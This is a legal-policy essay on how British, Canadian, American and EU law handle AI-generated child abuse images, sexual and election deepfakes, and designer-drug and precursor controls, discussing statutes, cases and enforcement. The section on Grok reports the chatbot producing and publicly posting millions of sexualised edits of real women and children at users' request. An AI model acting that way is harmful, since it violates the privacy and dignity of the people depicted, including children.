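The 1994 wording covered image generators without amendment. In October 2024 a judge in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to eighteen years in prison. Nelson had used software with AI features to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, which he sold online. He pleaded guilty to offences that included making and distributing indecent pseudo-photographs. The sentence was also for encouraging other men to rape children, so it doesn't show how long he would have received for the images alone. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether the images looked like photographs.

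Courts will still have to decide whether some stylised images count as photographic under the definition. If an image does, indecency is enough and the maximum sentence for making it is ten years; otherwise, the prosecutor must prove all three elements of the 2009 offence. As generators improve, more of their output will count as photographic.

AI did expose a gap in a related law. Since 2015 it has been an offence to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning advice about abusing children sexually. The law defined that abuse to include offences under the 1978 Act, except those involving pseudo-photographs. The offence therefore did not cover a guide to generating abuse images with AI, although using the guide would have been a crime. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, describes the gap in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026). The new Act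 closes it by extending the offence to both pseudo-photographs and prohibited images.

### Reaching the tool

The same factsheet identifies a larger gap in the law, which did not prohibit image models adapted to produce abuse images, although every image they produce is illegal. Offenders adapt general models for this purpose, sometimes to depict a particular child, and sell the adapted models to others. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them taken down, found one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

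The Crime and Policing Act 2026 bans tools that somebody has made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, or to help produce them. Making or adapting such a tool is an offence, and so is possessing, supplying or offering one. The tool can be a program, a computer file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years. The Act takes its definition of the images from the 1978 and 2009 Acts, except in Scotland, where only photographs and pseudo-photographs count.

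This part of British law depends on purpose rather than appearance. It resembles the old burglar's-tools offences but, unlike the statute in Benton's case, should not cover tools made for legitimate uses. A general image model is not made for misuse just because someone could misuse it. The factsheet says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The statute contains no exemption in those words, but the purpose requirement should have much the same effect. That requirement also excludes a general model released without safeguards, however often people misuse it.

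A person who possesses or supplies a generator has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Police, intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online safety regulator, have their own defences. A website that stores users' files commits no offence if it does not know that a file is a generator and removes it promptly on finding out.

### Testing without committing the offence

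The broad image offence also affected safety work. The 1978 Act provides a defence for a person with a "legitimate reason" to show or possess an image, as the text in UNODC's *Database of Legislation* confirms, but this defence does not cover making one. Someone who prompts a model to test whether it will produce abuse images has made one if it does. A narrower defence covers making an image when necessary to prevent or investigate crime, but few companies would want to rely on it in a criminal trial. The minister told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers could face prosecution, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

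The 2026 Act therefore lets the Secretary of State create defences, by regulations, for people whom the government has authorised to test technology. Testing can mean checking whether a model can produce illegal material, or investigating whether someone built it to do so. The second kind may help enforce the new offence, because a model's purpose is not visible in its files and investigators may need to run it. The regulations can impose conditions and fees, and can make it a crime to breach the conditions. Both Houses must approve the regulations in draft, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*.

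The testing power covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults as well as images of children. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that when the government announced the plan, some campaigners said it did not go far enough. The scheme is voluntary, so developers have no duty to test.

The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but its parts start at different times:

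| Part of the Act | Position |
|---|---|
| Image-generator offence (sections 72 to 74) | Enacted; not in force in late August 2026 |
| Wider ban on manuals (sections 75 and 76) | Enacted; not in force in late August 2026 |
| Power to create testing defences (sections 111 and 112) | In force since 29 June 2026, but gives testers no protection until ministers make regulations |
| Pornography in which a performer appears to be under 16 (section 107) | In force in England and Wales since 6 November 2026 |

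The Act lets the Secretary of State decide when the generator offence starts in England and Wales, and lets Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice decide for their own jurisdictions. The October guidance that announced the November start date for the pornography offences did not mention the generator offence.

### *R v. Sharpe*

Canada's Criminal Code covers any visual representation of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under eighteen and engaged in explicit sexual activity, as well as written material that advocates sexual activity with children. After officers seized stories and photographs from John Robin Sharpe, a Vancouver man, he argued that the ban on possession violated his freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Two British Columbia courts agreed.

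In *R v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada reversed the lower courts. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for six of the nine judges, read "person" to include imaginary people, so a drawing can count as child pornography. The test for age is whether a reasonable observer would think the image depicts someone under eighteen. The government had conceded that the ban restricted expression, so the dispute was over whether the restriction was justified.

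McLachlin held that it mostly was. But she thought the ban also caught material that posed little or no risk to children and mattered a great deal to the person who made it, such as a teenager's diary or sketches. Instead of striking the law down, she read two exceptions into it:

- written or visual material that a person creates alone and keeps alone, solely for personal use;
- recordings of lawful sexual activity that a person made or appears in, and keeps solely for private use.

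The exceptions apply to making the material as well as to possessing it. The other three judges would have upheld the law without them. At his later trial, Sharpe was convicted over the photographs and acquitted over the stories, which the judge found had artistic merit.

The first exception and the American protection for possession at home, which the Seventh Circuit applied in *Anderegg*, both shelter private imagination. They cover different people. The American rule depends on where the material is, and the Canadian one on who made it. For a realistic and obscene image of a child who does not exist, the results are:

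| | United States | Canada | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making it alone and keeping it at home | Keeping it is protected in the Seventh Circuit; making it is unsettled | Both protected | Crime |
| Downloading it and keeping it at home | Keeping it is protected in the Seventh Circuit; receiving it is a crime | Crime | Crime |
| Selling it | Crime | Crime | Crime |

*Sharpe* gives a clearer answer to the person who makes an image and never shares it. But the judges had diaries and drawings in mind, and AI makes it less clear when someone has made an image "alone". Someone who types a description into a generator has arguably created the image without help, or has arguably relied on a company's model and the people whose pictures trained it. The exception exists because such material expresses its maker's own thoughts, and that reason is also weaker when software supplies most of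 the detail.

### Why the wording survives in one place and not another

The phrases "depicted as", "appears to be" and "impression conveyed" all create result-based rules that depend on how old someone looks. Canadian and American courts ruled on such wording within about fifteen months of each other, and both governments offered much the same evidence about grooming and the encouragement of abuse.

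The difference lay in how much proof each constitution requires. The Charter allows "reasonable limits" on rights if the government can justify them, and McLachlin held that Parliament needed only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", not scientific proof. The First Amendment required a more direct link to abuse than Congress could show. Uncertain research therefore favoured the ban in Canada but counted against it in the United States.

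The remedies also differed. McLachlin added exceptions to a law that reached too far, while the American majority struck down the clause before it instead of adopting O'Connor's narrower reading.

British courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but they cannot strike it down. The Convention permits restrictions on expression that are necessary to prevent crime or protect others. In *R v Smethurst* (2001), the Court of Appeal rejected an argument that the 1978 Act breached the Convention's rights to privacy and free expression.

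### What a definition by appearance costs

The burden on fiction is easiest to see in the 2009 offence. In 2014 a court in Middlesbrough gave Robul Hoque a suspended prison sentence for possessing cartoon images, in what his lawyer called the first British case of its kind. The Act exempts films with a classification certificate, but comics have no equivalent, so a graphic novelist must rely on the work not being pornographic or obscene.

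The definition now covers adult performers as well. Until this year, a photograph was illegal only if the person in it was in fact under eighteen, though a generated picture could be illegal if the person in it merely looked under eighteen. Since 6 November it has been a crime to possess realistic pornography in which a reasonable person would think that a participant is, or is pretending to be, under 16. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that this covers adults role-playing as children, because such material risks making abuse seem normal. Pornographers in England can therefore no longer use the young-looking adult actors recommended in *Ferber*, though classified films are exempt and performers who keep a recording of themselves have a defence.

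The law has restricted art more by making people cautious than by convicting them. In 2007 police took a photograph of two young girls by the American artist Nan Goldin from the Baltic gallery in Gateshead, and prosecutors later decided that it was not indecent. That photograph showed real children, but a gallery showing synthetic pictures would face the same vague test of indecency. Index on Censorship's *Free Speech & The Law* (2020), a guide for people in the arts, warns that computer-generated images can be pseudo-photographs.

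The leading case on research is *Atkins v DPP*, in which a university lecturer said he had collected abuse images for academic study. The High Court accepted that research could be a legitimate reason for possession, but only for a genuine researcher who had no alternative to holding the material. This strict test is probably right for photographs of real abuse, but it fits synthetic images less well, since studying how a model fails may require producing them.

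### The European Union's revision

The EU's 2011 directive covers "realistic images" of children who do not exist. It lets member states exempt a person who makes such an image and keeps it solely for private use, provided that there is no risk of it spreading and that nobody used real abuse material to produce it. The last condition might deny this exemption to any image from a model trained on photographs of abuse. In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement that would explicitly cover AI-generated material and ban abuse manuals. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted to also criminalise AI systems designed or adapted primarily for these crimes, which is close to the British generator offence. It then began negotiating the final text with the Council, which represents national governments. The IWF was still urging the EU to act in autumn 2026, which suggests that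 the negotiations had not yet produced a law and that the 2011 directive still applied.

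## Deepfakes of real people: intimate images and election videos

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording, usually made with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. Unlike a wholly virtual image, it has a victim, so a ban does not have to depend on how it was made. Some American laws protect recognisable people who did not consent, mostly in sexual images. Others cover digitally altered media that gives a false impression, as California's did for election videos. Federal prosecutors are now using a 2025 law on intimate images, and no court appears to have ruled against it. A federal judge struck down both of California's election deepfake laws in August 2025.

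### Morphed images of children

The intimate-image laws borrow from an older rule about morphed images of children. A morphed image is a photograph altered to make a recognisable child appear in a sexual scene, usually by putting the child's face on an adult's body. Nobody abuses the child to make it, and such abuse was the most important fact in *Ferber*. Congress covered morphed images in a separate clause of its 1996 Act, which the plaintiffs in *Free Speech Coalition* did not challenge. Justice Kennedy remarked in passing that morphed images have more in common with the films in *Ferber* than wholly virtual ones do, because real children have a stake in them.

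Three federal appeals courts have built on his remark. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the defendant had put girls' faces on the bodies of adult women. He argued that no child had taken part in anything sexual, but the Second Circuit answered that the girls were the only recognisable people in the pictures. Hotaling had also added the girls' real names to many of the pictures.

Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer, testified as an expert witness for men accused of possessing CSAM. To show juries how hard it is to tell a real image from a fake, he altered stock photographs of two real girls, whose parents sued him. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit upheld a $300,000 award against him, reasoning that a morphed image leaves a lasting record that can damage a child's reputation and well-being. The court added that he could have made his point by combining two innocent pictures into a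 third innocent picture.

For the same reason, the Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Mecham* (2020) upheld the conviction of a man who had put his grandchildren's faces into adult pornography. But it rejected a longer sentence for sadistic images, because no child had taken part in a sex act.

These courts defined the injury as what the picture does to the child afterwards, rather than the making of it. Their reasoning is convincing when images circulate but weaker when only the maker has seen the picture. New Hampshire's highest court held in *State v. Zidel* (2008) that the state could not punish a man merely for possessing morphed pictures of girls. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit declined to treat such images as automatically unprotected, but upheld the ban because protecting children from this harm was a strong enough reason.

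AI has made these images much easier to produce, and prosecutors treat them as they treated the older ones. An Ohio man, Austin Pittman, received 14 years after admitting he had used AI to alter photographs and videos of real children he had access to, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*. He had also distributed images of real abuse, so it is unclear what sentence he would have received for the altered images alone. In September 2026 a Utah man received five years for possessing digitally altered CSAM, according to the department's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years' Imprisonment* (2026).

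A recognisable child makes the biggest legal difference in possession cases. *Anderegg* protects someone who keeps obscene images of imaginary children at home, but Hotaling and Mecham were both convicted of possessing altered images of real children.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act, element by element

A law review note by Pascale (2023) proposed treating sexual deepfakes of adults like morphed images of children, as a separate category outside the First Amendment, with the morphed-image statute as the model. Two years later Congress did something similar, though less strict. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a recognisable person without consent, whether they are genuine or fake. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and the criminal part took effect at once. For a fake, which the Act calls a "digital forgery", a prosecutor has to prove the following:

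| Element | Adult victim | Victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly publishing the forgery online | Same |
| Person shown | Identifiable | Same |
| Consent | The person did not consent to publication | Not an element |
| Subject | The person did not voluntarily expose it in a public or commercial setting, and it is not a matter of public concern | Not an element |
| Harm or purpose | The publisher intended harm, or harm resulted | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone |
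| Maximum prison term | 2 years | 3 years |

A person is identifiable if all or part of them appears in the image and it shows their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. Congress took this wording almost unchanged from the morphed-image law. The wording protects a woman whose face somebody has put on a stranger's body. Whether it also protects the stranger is less clear, as the victims' law firm C.A. Goldberg notes in *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*.

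Consent has to cover publication. Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to one other person, does not count as consent to publishing it online.

The definition of a forgery mentions how it was made, but is so broad that it excludes very little. It covers images created with "software, machine learning, artificial intelligence, or any other computer-generated or technological means", including altered photographs. An image made with old photo-editing software qualifies, as does one made with an image generator, and a prosecutor does not have to prove which the defendant used.

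The main requirement is that a reasonable person who views the image as a whole would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the victim. This standard is similar to the one Congress adopted in 2003 for virtual images of children, and it excludes cartoons and crude collages, even cruel ones.

The Act bans publishing sexual deepfakes but not making them, so someone who generates one of a colleague and keeps it commits no offence under it. Congress also left "publish" undefined. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) warns that a court could decide that sending an image to one person by direct message is not publishing it, and that courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. This gap could matter because a single message to a victim's employer can do as much damage as a public post.

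### The 48-hour removal duty

Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required any website or app that serves the public and mainly hosts users' content to let people request the removal of intimate images published without their consent. The duty also applies to sites that regularly publish such images, but not to email or internet access providers. A request must be signed, identify the image, and state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

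The Act may not clearly apply this duty to deepfakes. Its criminal part covers "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" in separate offences, but its removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions. The Congressional Research Service set out both readings without choosing between them. The broader reading, which includes deepfakes, is better because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. Congress also defined "digital forgery" for the whole Act, which would have been pointless if the term mattered only in the criminal part.

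Free-speech critics object more to the removal duty than to the crime. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, the law professor Jess Miers (2025) calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship" but accepts that the harm it addresses is serious. The law's text partly supports her criticism. A platform is immune from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith but risks a penalty if it leaves up an unlawful one, and the person who posted the image has no statutory right to object. The law firm ZwillGen likewise advises that the incentives strongly favour quick removal, even of disputed images.

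The removal duty also lacks two requirements that narrow the crime. A person requesting removal does not have to show that the image harmed anyone or that it is not a matter of public concern. Congress could add both requirements without weakening protection for most victims, since few of these images have any public importance.

### Prosecutions and enforcement

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was probably the first person convicted under the Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes how he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with real and AI-generated nude images, and sent fake pornographic videos of one of them to her co-workers. He also made sexual images using the faces of boys from his community. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene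 images of children and publishing digital forgeries. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September.

The new law can explain only a small part of that sentence. Publishing a forgery of an adult carries at most two years in prison, while producing obscene images of children under section 1466A carries five to twenty. Congress also cannot punish people retroactively, so the new law could apply only to what Strahler published after 19 May 2025, in the last few weeks of his campaign.

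By July 2026 the newsletter Court Watch had found three successful prosecutions involving manipulated images, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). All three defendants had pursued several women. Court Watch doubted that the Take It Down Act would do much about a former boyfriend or classmate who makes a fake of one person. Federal prosecutors have little reason to take such cases because the maximum sentence is two years. NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* points out that the Act does not expressly let victims sue. Federal law has let victims of real leaked images sue since 2022, but whether that right covers fakes is unsettled.

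In June 2026 the Justice Department also seized domains that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Two more sites were seized in October, in an operation that the U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) describes as targeting both CSAM and non-consensual intimate images.

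The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It wrote to Alphabet, Meta, Reddit and other large platforms before the May deadline (FTC, 2026). Victims can now report a platform that ignores a request (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which alter photos of clothed people to make them look naked. It told the companies that they appeared to have no removal process and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

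The Act does not prohibit offering such a tool, so the letters instead accuse the companies of failing to provide a way to complain. A company that only returns the finished picture to the customer who ordered it might argue that it is not a covered platform. Minnesota has tried to ban the technology itself. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in July 2026 to block that law on First Amendment grounds. Mike Masnick, editor of the blog Techdirt, has little sympathy for xAI but thinks the law is so broad that it is probably unconstitutional.

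The federal Act has not yet faced a comparable test. Strahler pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether the forgery offence is constitutional. A student note by Greeno (2025) suggests amendments to help the Act survive a challenge. If a court strikes down the removal duty, a severability clause should keep the criminal offences in force.

### Grok and the problem of scale

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok's account there to alter photographs of real women and children by undressing them, putting them in bikinis or changing their poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *New York Times*, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more, made over nine days according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized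 images*.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, produced a higher estimate that included men and children. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. It counted 12,995 (65 per cent) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the rate as 190 a minute and reports an estimate of 23,000 images of children.

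Sampling error barely affects the estimate of 3 million sexualised images, because the sample is large enough to fix the share to within about one percentage point. The figure for children rests on about 100 sampled images, so it could be off by a fifth in either direction. The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate more than sampling error does. CCDH also did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

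Many of these images probably fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act. An intimate image has to show nudity, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct, and a picture of a woman in a bikini shows none of these. Where an image did qualify, a prosecutor would still have to prove that a person knowingly published it, but the user had only asked for the image and a program had posted it.

The removal duty was not yet in force, but it would have given victims limited help. A victim has to find a picture before she can report it. At the rate CCDH estimated, Grok would have produced about 550,000 more sexualised images before the first 48-hour deadline expired. The platform only has to look for identical copies, so a slightly different picture made from the same photograph would need a new request.

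X restricted the feature on 14 January, though Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app was still generating undressed images of people. Police have since arrested several users for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. Masnick reports that xAI, which is itself being sued over the images, sued one of its users in July.

The legal scholar Noah Feldman (2026) argues in *Grok's digital fakes of real people are criminal assault* that Congress should extend the Act to any fake image that misuses a person's likeness. That would cover the bikini pictures, but also political satire, where California ran into trouble.

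### California's election laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that used an imitation of her voice to call her a "diversity hire". Elon Musk reposted it without the parody label. Governor Gavin Newsom posted in response that such a video should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills. Kohls sued the same day, and the docket of *Kohls v. Bonta* lists Newsom's post among his exhibits. The satirical website Babylon Bee, the video site Rumble and X joined the case.

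AB 2839 applied to people who distributed election material. For a video of a candidate, a claimant had to prove that:

- the defendant distributed it in the 120 days before an election;
- somebody had intentionally created or altered it by digital means, so that a reasonable person would wrongly take it for an authentic record;
- it showed the candidate doing or saying something they had not, in a way reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects;
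- the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

Satire was lawful only if it was labeled as manipulated. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label similar material around elections and to act on reports within 72 hours. It exempted satire.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and held it unconstitutional in August 2025. A law that singles out speech for its content must pass strict scrutiny, meaning the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drafted. Mendez accepted that fair elections are a compelling interest but found the law far too broad because it punished speech that was merely likely to harm a candidate, which is what most campaign speech about an opponent is meant to do. People could answer a false video with true information, and a candidate could already sue for defamation. The label the law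 required had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, which in Kohls's case would have filled the screen and spoiled the parody.

AB 2655 failed for an unrelated reason. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post and overrides inconsistent state law. California could argue that its law allowed only court orders, not damages, but section 230 also bars the lawsuit itself. The federal removal duty is less vulnerable because section 230 overrides state laws, not later Acts of Congress. But Congress did not specify how the two fit together.

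California appealed to the Ninth Circuit (No. 25-6138). As of 18 March 2026, Mendez's rulings stood and the court was still receiving briefs. In a brief that day, Liberty Legal Foundation (2026) argued that AB 2655 enables a "heckler's veto", in which people who dislike a speaker could silence them by complaining.

### Satire and older editing tools

Under AB 2839, any digital alteration was enough, with or without AI, so the law also covered ordinary editing. In 2019 somebody slowed down a genuine recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to make her sound drunk. That needed no AI, and a sensible law against deceptive video would cover it. But a law that covers all editing also covers the tools that satirists have used for decades.

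Limiting the ban to AI would not have solved the problem. In a 1950 Maryland Senate race, opponents of Millard Tydings circulated a composite photograph that appeared to show him with Earl Browder, a former leader of the American Communist Party, and Tydings lost. If a state bans that picture when a computer generates it but allows it when someone makes it with scissors, it is hard to argue that the ban is meant to prevent deception. Courts applying strict scrutiny often treat such a gap as evidence against a law. Even AB 2839's wider wording did not cover a video of a lookalike actor or a real clip with a false date.

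California's strongest reply is that voters discount what a candidate's enemies say about him but treat a recording as evidence, and a convincing fake released two days before a vote leaves no time for a correction to spread. The law also required knowledge or recklessness, as defamation law does when a public figure sues. Much satire fell outside the law because a reasonable person would not mistake an obvious parody for an authentic record.

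This is a good argument for a narrower law, but a weaker one for letting any recipient sue over a video that might damage a candidate. The Supreme Court has said that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. The fake Biden robocall of January 2024, which told New Hampshire Democrats to stay at home, was close to that. Under the broader rule, a satirist could not know beforehand whether a court would find the joke obvious, so the only safe option was to add the label.

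### Records and depictions

The intimate-image laws may be less secure than their record so far suggests. In *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, a *Michigan Law Review* article, Benjamin Sobel (2026) argues that these laws use the language of fact, as if the harm were deception, but ban something else. They refer to "forgeries" and to images "indistinguishable" from authentic ones. Yet the typical law also covers images that nobody would believe, and a disclaimer does not excuse the person who posts one, as Jacob Noti-Victor explains in a review for Jotwell.

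Existing law doesn't explain well why a deepfake would be banned even when it is openly presented as fake. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and such a deepfake doesn't contain one. Laws against exposing private facts apply only if the facts are true. Sobel concludes that the wrong is the offensive use of someone's likeness, which causes harm whether or not anybody is fooled.

Sobel supports his argument with a distinction from semiotics, the study of signs. A photograph records an event, while a deepfake, like a drawing, only depicts one. Reasons for restricting records therefore do not automatically apply to depictions. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld bans on sharing genuine intimate photographs, largely to protect privacy, but a fake reveals nothing private about its victim. Sobel thinks the bans on deepfakes are right, but he also thinks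 courts will have to admit that these bans forbid expression for being outrageous. The US Supreme Court has usually been hostile to such laws, including bans on burning the flag.

The morphed-image cases only partly support him. The court in *Boland* described a fake as a record, which is the confusion he complains about. But in *Mecham*, the Fifth Circuit knew that no child had taken part, and reduced the defendant's sentencing exposure for that reason. It upheld the ban because of the harm to the children's reputations.

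Sobel's argument exposes an ambiguity in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Suppose someone posts a realistic sexual fake of a classmate with "AI-generated" printed across it. If the label makes the image distinguishable from a real one, anyone can avoid the law by adding a label, and the classmate is hardly better off. If it doesn't, the Act punishes a picture that deceives no one. The Senate has passed a bill, *S. 1837*, that expressly counts an image as a forgery whatever its label or context. That is better for victims, but it would force a court to decide the question Sobel raises.

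The Act has a fairly good answer because it leaves public debate alone. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let Jerry Falwell, a famous preacher, recover damages for an outrageous parody, because outrage is too subjective a standard for public debate. The Act's forgery offence for adults excludes matters of public concern and requires harm or an intent to cause it. A fake of a private person, made without consent and serving no public purpose, is very different from the parody of Falwell.

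Sobel's complaint about mismatched language does not apply to California's election laws, which did target falsity. They covered only media that would pass for a real recording, and under AB 2839 a label was a defence for satire. AB 2839 failed because the false statements it targeted were about politicians during an election, and AB 2655 was also open to attack on that ground.

In July 2025, an episode of the cartoon *South Park* ended with a realistic fake of Donald Trump walking naked through a desert, which is an awkward case for both approaches. The forgery offence almost certainly does not apply, because the scene is political satire and too absurd to mistake for a real recording. The removal duty has no exception for satire or for obvious fakes. If the scene counts as intimate and the duty covers fakes, a video platform would have 48 hours to take the clip down after a valid request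 from Trump.

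## Drugs and chemical weapons: lists, families, effects and purposes

Makers of illegal drugs were replacing banned substances with close chemical relatives long before anyone designed molecules with AI. Governments have responded with several kinds of definition: lists of named chemicals, bans on whatever resembles a listed drug, bans on whole chemical families, and a ban on almost anything that alters the mind. The Chemical Weapons Convention depends mainly on what the holder of a chemical intends to do with it. Courts and inspectors have applied most of these definitions for years, so there is a fair amount of evidence about how well each one works over time.

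### Precursor lists

A precursor is a chemical used to make a drug. Most precursors also have ordinary industrial uses, so governments can't simply ban them. Under the UN's 1988 convention against drug trafficking, governments must monitor trade in the precursors named in two tables, and must make it a crime to supply one knowing that the buyer will make illegal drugs with it. Because this control is based on a list, someone who sells an unlisted chemical commits no offence under that part of the treaty, although national law may treat the sale as helping to make drugs.

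The system works well for the chemicals on the tables. An exporting country can notify the importing country before a shipment leaves, and the importing country can object. According to the UN, more than 190 countries and territories took part in the online version in 2025 and monitored over 34,000 planned shipments.

Adding a chemical takes four steps:

1. A government, or the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which oversees the drug treaties, notifies the UN Secretary-General.
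2. Governments comment, and the INCB assesses the chemical. It has to find that illicit makers use it frequently and that the resulting drugs cause serious enough problems to justify international action. It also considers lawful uses and how easily makers could switch to something else.
3. The 53 countries on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote, and a listing needs a two-thirds majority.
4. The decision takes full effect 180 days after the Secretary-General communicates it to governments, many of which then have to amend their own laws.

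Some of the delay is administrative, but the second step would cause a delay even if officials acted instantly. The INCB can't find that makers frequently use a chemical until they are already doing so, which means a new substitute normally starts out unlisted. The requirement helps limit the paperwork that every listing creates for lawful traders.

In the foreword to its precursors report for 2018, the INCB acknowledged that the framework did not adequately deal with unlisted chemicals, including "designer" precursors that makers create to get around the tables. The Commission listed two precursors of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, in 2017, three more in 2022 and two more in 2024. The INCB also keeps a watch list of unlisted chemicals and asks companies to report suspicious orders. It can add to that list quickly, but companies take part voluntarily.

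### "Substantially similar" drugs

In 1986 the United States tried to get ahead of new drugs with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. American law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules, and the strictest, Schedule I, is for those with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Under the 1986 Act, courts treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if the defendant intended people to consume it and it is an "analogue" of a drug in Schedule I or II. Most courts have required prosecutors to prove two things about it:

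- Its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of the listed drug.
- Its effect on the central nervous system is substantially similar or greater, or the defendant claimed or intended that it would be.

This is a resemblance definition, like the American ban on computer images "indistinguishable from" photographs of real children. But few jurors can compare two molecules as they would two pictures, and chemists have no agreed measure of how similar the molecules must be. Trials therefore depend on expert witnesses who may disagree, and one jury's verdict on a substance does not bind the next. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado held the Act too vague to apply to one drug, because scientists could not agree on how to decide whether it qualified. Most other challenges have failed.

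The Supreme Court dealt with the defendant's state of mind in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. He charged $15 a gram, and the store resold them for $30 to $70. Using language from the Act, he labelled some of the powder "not for human consumption" or free of listed drugs and their analogues. The trial judge told jurors they could convict only if McFadden knowingly distributed a substance with effects like those of a controlled drug and intended people to consume it. They convicted him on all nine counts.

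The Supreme Court found those instructions inadequate. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that ordinary drug law requires a defendant to know he is dealing with a controlled substance, and that Congress had told courts to treat analogues the same way. A prosecutor can prove this knowledge by either of two routes:

- The defendant knew that the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was.
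- The defendant knew the features that make it an analogue, meaning its structure and its effects, even if he had never heard of the Act.

McFadden argued that a looser reading would make the Act unconstitutionally vague. Thomas replied that the text was clear, and that a knowledge requirement reduces any vagueness. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough to convict someone who does not know that the law controls it. He asked readers which of two common cough suppressants, both also used recreationally, is a controlled substance.

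The ruling protects sellers who honestly don't know what they have, but it also makes ignorance useful as a defence. Few street-level dealers know the structure of what they sell, so prosecutors usually have to show that a defendant knew the product was illegal. Courts accept circumstantial evidence of this, such as concealment and evasive behaviour towards the police. Later in 2015, in *United States v. Makkar*, a federal appeals court reversed the convictions of two Oklahoma shopkeepers because the judge had let jurors infer that the shopkeepers knew a product's structure from their knowledge of its effects. The shopkeepers had offered to stop selling the product while the authorities tested it.

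A new molecule that has the effect of a listed drug but does not resemble it chemically is not an analogue, so the structure requirement is the weak point of analogue laws. Software that searches for molecules by their effect could find more such molecules.

### Whole families

A family control covers a group of related substances, including ones that nobody has made yet. For example, in February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily put a class of fentanyl's chemical relatives in Schedule I. Fentanyl itself stayed in Schedule II because doctors use it for pain. The class is defined by chemical structure and contains thousands of substances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Nobody knows what many of them do, which seems to have stopped the DEA from making the ban permanent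 by itself. Congress extended the order several times and then made the ban permanent in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025).

Proof is much easier than under the Analogue Act. A chemist identifies the substance and checks it against the structural criteria, so nobody has to argue about what "substantially" means. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances that meet the criteria, but unlisted substances that meet them are also illegal.

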